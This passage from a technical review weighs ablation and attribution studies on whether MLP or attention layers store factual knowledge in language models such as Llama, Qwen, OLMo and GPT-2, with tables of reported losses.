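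Requiring a long answer doesn't by itself make a task fragile either. Shrestha and colleagues also had the damaged models summarise news articles, which involves writing a passage but no calculation. Summaries stayed about as good after the removal of most blocks, and got much worse only when the model began to produce degenerate text.

In these experiments, removing certain blocks harmed maths much more than trivia, which is one half of a double dissociation. But these blocks may not be specific to maths. Without block 23, Qwen also made many more errors in matching brackets when it wrote code. The block may help keep track of exact symbols, which maths and code require and trivia mostly doesn't.

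### Choosing an answer and writing one

How much an ability seems to suffer depends heavily on how researchers test it. Song and colleagues removed single blocks from Llama-3.1-8B and tested maths in two ways. On MathQA, where the model only has to favour the right option, accuracy fell by at most six points, or eight on a second scoring measure. On GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, accuracy fell by 60 points or more when they removed the blocks that mattered most. The two tests also use different problems, and a model that starts close to guessing on MathQA has less accuracy to lose. Even so, anyone who used only MathQA would conclude that no block matters much for maths.

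When Song and colleagues removed an early block, scores on HellaSwag, another multiple-choice test, fell by up to 30 points. Removing a middle or late block hardly changed them. As with MMLU, the multiple-choice format may be hiding damage from removing middle blocks, so these scores may not show the loss of factual recall that we would expect if models store facts in their middle layers.

Song and colleagues came closer to testing recall by asking a model school science questions from OpenBookQA with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. With the evidence, the model scored higher, and its score fell less when they removed a block. The evidence helped most when they removed a middle or deeper block.

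The memory view predicts this, since a model that can read the answer relies less on its weights. But the evidence also makes the questions easier. If a model gives the right option a much higher probability than the others, it can take more damage of any kind before its answer changes. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have to compare the trivia with reading questions on which the intact model scores equally low.

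Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the blocks from several models, then tried to repair the models by training them on answers written by the intact versions. After this training, Llama kept about 90% of its original score on seven multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, but only 63.4% on tests that required it to write maths answers, code and summaries.

Even training on the right kind of problem didn't close the gap. These are the scores on GSM8K after the researchers retrained all the remaining weights on similar maths problems:

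| Model | Intact | After removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

If the removed blocks had mainly held facts, we would expect retraining to restore maths but leave a lasting gap on tests such as MMLU. The results were closer to the reverse. However, none of the tests with written answers requires recalling facts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of choosing or writing an answer from the effect of using knowledge or calculation. Testing the retrained models on TriviaQA would have separated the two.

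### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Another way to separate memory from reading is to give a model a prompt that contradicts what it learned in training. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the subject. A model could answer from memory or from the prompt. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly without the false statement, so it must have stored the fact somewhere.

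One study tested vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, with questions that either named the subject or came with a picture of it. The difference was sometimes large. Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered country for 2% of buildings when the question named the building, and for 83% when the model was given a picture instead.

To find out where the remembered answers came from, Paraselli and colleagues removed five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, but only at the tokens of the subject's name or picture. They measured the model's preference as

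margin = log P(remembered answer) − log P(supplied answer)

A positive margin favours memory over the prompt. When the question showed a picture, removing early MLP layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B moved the margin strongly towards the prompt. In Ministral-3-8B, removing layers 9 to 14 caused the largest shift. When the question named the subject, the same removals shifted the margin much less.

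This seems to be because the MLP layers had already stopped promoting the remembered answer in the named cases. When Paraselli and colleagues prevented the name's tokens from attending to the false statement, the model shifted back towards the remembered answer. Most of this shift disappeared when they held the MLP outputs at the name to their earlier values. So the name's tokens normally pick up the false statement early enough to change what the MLP layers do, while a picture takes longer to process.

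This is better evidence for selective damage than the comparison with function words. Both answers are of the same type and are alternatives in the same sentence, so a general loss of fluency shouldn't favour one over the other. The damaged models also rarely gave any answer other than the remembered or supplied one. Ministral did so more often than the others, but its results followed the same pattern when the researchers excluded those answers.

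The main weakness is that MLP layers at a picture's tokens may help the model recognise the Eiffel Tower rather than recall where it is. The prompt describes only one building, so a model that didn't recognise the picture could repeat the location it had just read. Paraselli and colleagues partly checked this by putting a picture in the false statement and a name in the question. Removing early MLP layers at the name then moved Qwen and Gemma towards the location given in the false statement. A written name is easier to recognise than a picture, but early MLP layers may help the model recognise names too.

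Birth years are an exception. Removing MLP layers at the subject didn't move the models towards the year supplied in the prompt, whether the question used a name or a picture. The researchers suggest that the models may store birth years differently or not at all. But they had kept only years that the models could recall, so the models must either have had another way to retrieve them or have already stopped using them when the prompt gave a different year.

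The experiment supports the memory view for MLP layers at the subject's tokens, roughly where causal tracing finds its early effect. It doesn't show what happens when researchers remove the same layers at every token, which also removes whatever those layers do for the words of the question and the supplied statement.

### Middle MLP layers and questions about a conversation

If middle MLP layers only supplied facts, a model should be able to answer questions without them when the answers are in the prompt. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) tested models on invented conversations with small changes. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the other says he didn't. Changing "didn't" to "did" reverses the answer to a later question about the oranges. Knowing facts about the world helps little here, because Noah and the oranges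 are invented.

Vashistha and colleagues zeroed one MLP layer at a time in Phi-3.5-mini, which has 32 of them. Accuracy fell when they removed layer 2, 9 or 16, and rose when they removed layer 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 or 31. Layers 9 and 16 are at 28% and 50% depth, so at least two MLP layers in or near the middle seem to help the model follow what a prompt says.

This is weak evidence about any single layer. The researchers classed a layer as useful if removing it lowered accuracy at all, and as harmful if removing it raised accuracy at all, so some of the changes may be noise. The questions also all have yes-or-no answers. On the hand-written conversations, the intact model got 66% of the questions right when the answer was "yes" and 86% when it was "no", so removing a layer could raise the model's accuracy just by making it answer "yes" more often.

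The rises still matter for interpreting losses on trivia, because a middle MLP layer can push a model towards a wrong answer on one task and be useful on another. Removing the layer therefore changes the balance between abilities as well as their level, and a drop in recall alone can't distinguish the two effects.

### Removing memorised directions instead of whole layers

An MLP layer may contain both specific facts and general-purpose computation. If so, removing the whole layer would always damage both. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate the two within the MLP weights of OLMo-2 7B.

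They used curvature, which describes how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights move slightly in a given direction. If the model has memorised a passage, a small change in the direction that the passage depends on can stop the model from reproducing it, so the curvature for that passage is high. But different passages depend on different directions. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average of 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. Averaged over many texts, the directions behind memorised passages therefore have lower curvature than those behind general abilities.

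Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens of text. As in LASER, they split each MLP matrix into pieces that each link one input direction to one output direction, but they scored each piece by its curvature:

curvature of a piece ≈ μ × λ

μ measures how strongly ordinary text activates the input direction, and λ measures how strongly the model's error responds to the output direction. They kept the highest-scoring pieces until these made up a chosen share of the total score, and deleted the rest. For example, if two input directions have μ of 9 and 1, and two output directions have λ of 9 and 1, the four pieces score 81, 9, 9 and 1. Keeping 90% of the total leaves only two pieces.

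After the edit, the model recited far fewer memorised passages and became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. It could still find facts in a supplied text and do general logical reasoning, and it improved on some reasoning tasks. Performance fell more on tasks for which the model relied more on the deleted pieces, which suggests that the deletion itself caused the pattern.

Comparing recall of a fact with finding one in a text is the right kind of control, and this result is the clearest case of selective damage to MLP weights. But arithmetic got worse along with recall, so the damage doesn't separate facts from all other abilities. Perhaps models partly memorise sums as they memorise capitals, or perhaps both tasks need unusually precise directions that few other tasks use.

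The finding also doesn't carry over to whole layers. Merullo and colleagues spared the directions that most texts use, but dropping an MLP layer removes those too. If facts and general abilities share a layer, the selective result is a reason to expect broad damage from dropping the whole layer. The result doesn't point to the middle layers in particular either, since the researchers report that they could localise recitation-related directions to some early and late layers.

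### What a purpose-built memory changes

Damage mainly to factual recall would be strong evidence that a component supplies facts, but broad damage is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Engram, a memory that DeepSeek built into a language model, helps show why. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes it as a large table of vectors. The model uses the last two or three tokens of the text to look up vectors in the table, and the surrounding context determines how much of the result it uses.

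The researchers trained models with 30 blocks on the same 262 billion tokens. One had ordinary MLP layers. Another had a mixture of experts instead, which added about 22.6 billion weights without increasing the number used for each token. A third had an Engram table of 5.7 billion weights in place of some of the experts, with lookups at layers 2 and 15.

| Test | Ordinary MLP layers | Mixture of experts | Fewer experts, with Engram |
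|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| DROP (reading, often with numbers) | 41.6 | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 |

The extra MLP weights raised TriviaQA by 15.8 points, but also DROP by 14.1 and GSM8K by 22.9. Added MLP capacity therefore isn't useful only, or even mainly, for facts. These weights were spread through the whole network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the middle layers.

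Replacing some experts with the Engram memory raised scores by only 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, compared with 5.0 on BBH and 3.3 on DROP. This is surprising for a component built to store things. The researchers suggest that a model normally uses several layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one particular person. If it can look up such phrases early, later layers are free for other work. In support of this, they found that the internal states at layer 5 of the model with Engram were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

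The models with and without Engram were trained separately, so the one without it learned to work without it, unlike a model that loses a part after training. But if storing phrases in a table improves reasoning, losing a store of facts might damage reasoning too. A model that fails to identify the people in a problem may also fail to solve it. Some damage to other abilities is therefore compatible with the memory view, but that view still needs an explanation for why maths sometimes suffers more than recall.

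### Losses by ability

None of these studies tests both halves of a double dissociation by removing MLP layers from one model. Qwen2.5-7B seems the best model for such a test, because its critical block for maths lies outside the window where removing MLP layers did the most harm to factual answers. Researchers could remove MLP layers 12 to 18 and, separately, the same number around layer 23. After each removal, they could test the model on written trivia answers, short sums, and questions about invented facts in the prompt, such as the location of the Harlow Tower. The three kinds of question would need answers of similar length, and the intact model would need to do equally well on each.

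The losses that the existing studies report are hard to compare directly, since they use different models, removals and measures:

| Ability | What the researchers removed | Loss | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia answers | Seven neighbouring MLP layers | Log-probability falls by 9.6 | *Look Before You Leap* |
| Trivia answers | Seven neighbouring attention layers | Log-probability falls by 3.9 | *Look Before You Leap* |
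| Function words | Seven MLP layers in the peak window | Close to none | *Look Before You Leap* |
| Trivia answers | One block | At most 10–30% | Nepal and colleagues |
| Maths problems | One critical block | 60–80% | Nepal and colleagues |
| Maths problems | The MLP layer of Llama's block 18 | Nearly as much as the whole block | Nepal and colleagues |
| Short sums, first token only | One block near the middle of Llama | Substantial | Shrestha and colleagues |
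| Summarising an article | One block | Small for most blocks | Shrestha and colleagues |
| Maths, choosing an option | One block | At most 6–8 points | Song and colleagues |
| Maths, writing a solution | One block | 60 points or more at the worst blocks | Song and colleagues |
| Remembered facts that the prompt contradicts | Five MLP layers, at the subject's picture only | Strong shift to the supplied answer | Paraselli and colleagues |
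| Questions about a conversation | One MLP layer | A fall for layers 2, 9 and 16, a rise for seven others | Vashistha and colleagues |
| Recalling facts, arithmetic | Low-curvature directions in MLP weights | A consistent fall | Merullo and colleagues |
| Finding facts in a text, logical reasoning | Low-curvature directions in MLP weights | Little or none | Merullo and colleagues |

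## Whether attention layers also hold facts, and whether this depends on the model

Attention layers, like MLP layers, consist of trained weights that can store facts. The popular explanation, however, is that MLP layers store the facts and attention layers only carry them to where they are used. If attention layers in ordinary models do store facts, comparing the damage from removing each kind of layer is not a reliable way to find where facts are stored.

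### How an attention head can store a fact

After an attention head has weighted the tokens, it multiplies their vectors by a value matrix and an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. These matrices can change the information they move, although people often describe this step as copying. For example, they could turn the vector for "France" into the vector for "Paris", in which case the attention layer would store the link between the two in these matrices.

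Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how many such links a matrix can hold. Let W be the product of the value and output matrices. To link each subject vector kᵢ to an answer vector vᵢ, we can build W as a sum with one term per link:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

For a subject x, the head then produces

Wx = v₁(k₁·x) + v₂(k₂·x) + … + v_N (k_N·x)

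This is Garcia and colleagues' formula for a fact-storing MLP layer, without the squares. For vectors of length 1, the right answer again gets weight 1, and the others get little because random vectors with many entries are almost at right angles. Suppose the vectors have 1,000 entries and W holds 10,000 links. The output's dot product with the right answer's vector is about 1, while its dot product with a wrong answer's vector is typically within about 0.1 of zero. The matrix can therefore hold many more links than the vectors have entries. Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of links that can be stored grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, both for a matrix like this and for an MLP layer.

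A factual question also contains a relation, such as "capital of". Nichani and colleagues describe two ways a one-block model can answer such a question. In the first, the attention layer stores all the facts. It turns "France" into a mixture of all the answers about France, and "capital of" into a mixture of all capitals. "Paris" is the only answer in both mixtures, so it gets the highest score. In the second, the attention layer only copies the subject and the relation, and the MLP layer maps the pair to "Paris". Either design can answer every question correctly if the layer that stores the facts is large enough.

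They also trained one-block models on 1,024 invented facts. Accuracy stayed near 100% with fewer MLP weights and more attention weights, as long as the attention layer was large enough to pick out the relevant words.

At one stage of training, the models had learned the relation but not the subject. Asked for the capital of France, a model at this stage would name a random capital. The memory view predicts this kind of error when a model loses MLP layers, but a model that stored its facts in attention weights could make the same error. So seeing this error in a damaged model wouldn't show which kind of layer had held the fact.

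### Models trained without MLP layers

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested storage in deeper models, which they trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. Because they had drawn the details at random, they could calculate how much information a model had learned. A birth city chosen from 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and all the details of one person take about 47. They then compared models by

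capacity ratio = bits of knowledge stored ÷ number of weights

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral architectures stored about 2 bits per weight. (The exact figure is less certain, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6.) GPT-2 models trained without any MLP layers stored the same amount per weight. Attention weights can therefore store as much per weight as the mix of attention and MLP weights in an ordinary model. A model without MLP layers still stores less in total, because these layers contain two thirds of the weights in a GPT-2 block.

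MLP layers did help when each fact was presented only 100 times. The ordinary GPT-2 design then stored about 1 bit per weight, and removing all the MLP layers reduced this by a factor of more than 1.5. Shrinking them to a quarter of their size made almost no difference. This suggests that MLP layers help a model learn facts from fewer presentations, but don't need to be large.

Allen-Zhu and Li also doubt that each layer holds its own separate share of the knowledge. In models near their storage capacity, removing the last block could destroy much more than that block's share, which would be one twelfth in a 12-block model. They mention this experiment only briefly and give no figures, but it is another reason not to equate the knowledge lost when a layer is removed with the knowledge stored in that layer.

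### Three interventions in 17 models

These experiments show what attention layers can do. To find out what these layers do in ordinary models, Choe, Cho and colleagues extended causal tracing beyond the GPT family in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They tested five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models and four models that DeepSeek made by further training Qwen and Llama models. On 100 CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly, they intervened at the last subject token in three ways.

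1. *Restoring.* They hid the subject with noise, restored the clean output of an attention or MLP layer, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.
2. *Severing.* They restored a clean state of the stream but kept the output of an attention or MLP layer at its noisy value. They then measured how much of the recovery disappeared.
3. *Zeroing.* They set the outputs of five neighbouring attention or MLP layers to zero and collected the model's top 50 tokens. They counted how many were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

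The third measure adapts the attributes rate from Geva and colleagues, which required exact matches. The looser rule still has a sharp cut-off, so "computer" and "laptop" count as a match, but the pair "movie" and "cinema" falls just below it.

The main results cover four models. The severing columns show how much of the recovery disappeared when Choe and colleagues severed the layers where the effect was most concentrated.

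| Model | Restoring: stronger early effect | Severing attention | Severing MLP | Zeroing: early layers singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.3% | 69.5% | MLP |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MLP | 10.8% | 89.4% | MLP |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8.3% | 83.6% | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | −0.1% | 83.6% | Attention |

In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, most of the effect of restoring attention came from the fourth layer, near the input. Restoring and zeroing therefore both suggest that these two models recall facts with early attention layers. Severing suggests the opposite, because by that measure the Qwen model depends on its MLP layers even more than GPT-2 XL does.

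Choe and colleagues think severing underestimates the contribution of attention layers, because information blocked at one attention layer can still reach the same position through another. An MLP layer works on each position separately and has no such alternative route. They therefore trust zeroing more.

Another explanation requires no facts in the attention layers. Suppose the fourth attention layer identifies the subject, and later MLP layers look up facts about it. Restoring the attention layer's output would then bring back the answer by giving the MLP layers the subject's identity. Severing the attention layer would do little, because the restored stream would already identify the subject. Zeroing early attention layers would leave the MLP layers with no subject to look up. This is the "sequence" from the toy example, in which one layer supplies a code for the landmark and another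 supplies "Seattle".

This explanation fits the attention results, but it also predicts a large loss from zeroing the MLP layers that do the look-up. Choe and colleagues report that attention layers contributed more than MLP layers when they ran the zeroing test on Qwen models. The two findings are compatible if the look-up is spread over more than five MLP layers, but nobody has shown that it is.

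Choe and colleagues also repeated the restoring experiment with single-token subjects, and the Qwen and DeepSeek models still showed a stronger early attention effect than the GPT models. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that the fourth attention layer only joins the parts of a name, such as "Space" and "Needle". The layer could still be adding a fuller description of the subject, and the experiment doesn't show whether that description includes the answer.

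### How far the Qwen exception goes

The four models in the main results have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, while most of the dropping experiments used models with 7 to 70 billion. Choe and colleagues also tested larger models, including Qwen2.5-14B, and report that early attention layers were central in most Qwen models when they used zeroing. But the pattern doesn't follow model families neatly:

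- In Llama-3.2-3B, restoring pointed to early MLP layers, but zeroing pointed to early attention layers.
- In GPT-2 Large, restoring showed a substantial early attention effect as well as an MLP effect.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B depended on both kinds of layer, and the 7B version gave inconsistent results.

The DeepSeek models also don't provide independent confirmation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its R1 model. It has the Qwen architecture and started from Qwen weights, so we should expect it to resemble Qwen. The version built on Llama-8B followed the Llama pattern. The evidence for the exception therefore comes only from Qwen models and their descendants, and we can infer little from it about DeepSeek's own architecture.

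It isn't clear why Qwen models would differ. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type, tokenizer and vocabulary size, and none of these explained the results. For example, the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B are wider than those of GPT-2 XL but narrower than those of Llama-3.1-8B, and both of those models showed the MLP pattern. The cause could be a combination of design choices, or the training.

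### Which layers get credit for an answer

Attention layers also get much of the credit when researchers measure what each layer adds to the final answer. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, did this with TriviaQA questions that had six types of answer. They tested 1,350 questions on GPT-2 Large and 3,141 on Llama-7B. They scored each layer by

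importance = log P(answer, with the layer's output) − log P(answer, without it)

They found these probabilities by applying the model's output matrix to the stream at the end of the prompt, without running the later layers. The table shows the scores summed over all the layers of each kind.

| Type of answer | Llama-7B, attention | Llama-7B, MLP | GPT-2 Large, attention | GPT-2 Large, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
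| Language | 6.28 | 1.74 | 7.46 | 0.63 |
| Country | 6.42 | 2.90 | 6.62 | 1.67 |
| Month | 5.10 | 3.05 | 4.82 | 2.81 |
| Capital | 5.03 | 4.30 | 6.61 | 1.89 |
| Colour | 3.81 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Number | 2.22 | 5.60 | 2.75 | 4.70 |

In both models, attention layers contribute more to languages, countries, months and capitals, and MLP layers contribute more to numbers. Which kind of layer holds a fact may therefore depend on the kind of fact.

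Zeroing confirmed that some attention heads matter much more for certain kinds of answer than for others. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the ten most important of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads for one type of answer, the probability of correct answers fell by an average of 48.2% for that type but only 8.7% for unrelated types. Removing attention heads can therefore cause the kind of selective damage that the memory view predicts for MLP layers.

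But a head can be credited with an answer that another layer supplied, because Yu and Ananiadou's scores count only what each layer adds at the end of the prompt. If an MLP layer had already added "German" to the stream at the subject's name, the head that moved it to the end would be credited with it. Heads sometimes do more than copy. Geva and colleagues found that the weights of a single head already linked the subject to the answer in about a third of the cases they examined. Yu and Ananiadou's scores can't distinguish those cases from ones where the head only moved the answer.

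Yu and Ananiadou looked for the neurons that activate the important parts of the attention layers, and found them mainly in shallow and middle MLP layers. Zeroing the 1,000 most important of these neurons for each question lowered the probability of the right answer by 95% in both models, while zeroing 1,000 random ones lowered it by about 1%. So even when attention produces the answer, it depends on earlier MLP layers. When Yu and Ananiadou translated these neurons into words, most had no clear connection to the answer. The neurons may help identify the subject, or they may store the fact in a form this method doesn't reveal.

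In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found a similar division as they followed OLMo-7B through training. Using 160 facts, they traced which attention heads and MLP layers contributed to each word. The number of heads that contributed only to particular answers rose from 11 in the first snapshot to 99 in the final model. Most of the 32 MLP layers contributed to words throughout the sentences.

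This comparison unfairly favours attention as the specialised part. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and some of them could be specialised even if the layer as a whole contributes to almost every word. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also acknowledge using a stricter threshold for MLP layers than for heads.

The set of specialised heads also changed a lot during training. The overlap between the set at 838 billion tokens and the set in the final model, at about 2.7 trillion, was only 0.2, where 1 means the sets are identical. The model could already produce most of the facts at 838 billion tokens, so either the facts moved between heads or many of these heads were passing on facts stored elsewhere.

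### Reciting a text and recalling a fact

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, conclude that deep attention layers are mainly responsible for memorisation. They tested whether six GPT-Neo and Pythia models could continue passages they had memorised word for word. The GPT-Neo models were given the first 150 tokens of each passage and had to reproduce the next 50.

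One study bypassed the attention layer in one block at a time by making each token attend only to itself, rather than zeroing the layer's output. The value and output matrices still acted on the token's own vector, but no information moved between tokens. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 24 blocks, bypassing attention in roughly the last quarter of the blocks greatly reduced exact recitation and hardly affected benchmark scores. Bypassing it in early blocks made the model incoherent. Larger models recited more of the text despite the bypass.

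Recitation depends on the exact wording of the text so far, and a model can lose the ability to recite the next sentence of an article without losing the facts in it. ARC-Easy, which tests school science, was one of the benchmarks on which performance held up when Menta and colleagues bypassed deep attention layers. If anything, this suggests that factual knowledge can survive a loss of recitation.

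The experiment also leaves in place the weights that could store an association. It shows that reciting a passage requires deep attention layers to move information between tokens, but not that those layers' weights contain the passage. Menta and colleagues didn't test MLP layers either, so they can't say whether attention or MLP layers matter more.

### Cheap to remove, but not necessarily empty

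In Llama-7B, the most important layer for languages, capitals and countries is attention layer 23 of 32, counting from zero. That is deep enough to be a typical target for the dropping experiments, in which removing deep attention layers causes a small loss and removing MLP layers causes a larger one. If the size of the loss showed how many facts a layer holds, deep attention layers would hold few and MLP layers would hold many, which is hard to reconcile with the importance of layer 23.

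If the weights of the deep attention layers hold some of the facts, then removing a layer that holds facts can do little damage. A small loss therefore doesn't mean the layer holds few facts, and there is no reason to assume that a large loss means it holds many. If the deep attention layers only deliver facts, removing them should still interrupt the delivery. The small loss would then be evidence of backup routes, not of where the facts are.

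In Qwen models, the attention layers that seem to matter for facts are near the input, and the usual rules for choosing which layers to drop mostly keep them. Qwen3's larger losses after some of its attention layers are removed therefore don't confirm the Qwen2.5 results, because the two findings probably concern different layers as well as different generations of the model.

Defenders of the memory view can reasonably reply that an attention layer may be able to store facts but rarely do so in a model that also has MLP layers. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with 100 presentations give this some support, because MLP layers helped most with rarer facts, and many facts are rare in real training text. They also estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, so such a model might not need to store facts in its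 attention weights.

The reply is weaker for models near their storage capacity. If a GPT-2 model stores 2 bits per weight overall but keeps all its facts in the MLP layers, which have two thirds of the weights in each block, those weights must hold about 3 bits each. That is possible, but Allen-Zhu and Li think it more likely that the attention layers store facts too.

Dugan and colleagues also thought a transformer might store facts in its attention weights, so they designed a score, fact-adaptive accuracy, to check whether it was taking its facts from the MLP layer or had memorised them in those weights. The score exceeded 99% in their modified models, but the MLP layer in those models already contained the facts, whereas in an ordinary model both kinds of layer learn at the same time.

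Successful edits to MLP layers also show only that these layers can take in facts, not that the model normally uses them to store facts. To find out which layers a model uses, researchers could extend the transplant test by moving only the attention layers or only the MLP layers from the trained copy into the untrained one. Running this test on both a Llama and a Qwen model would show whether they put new facts in different places.
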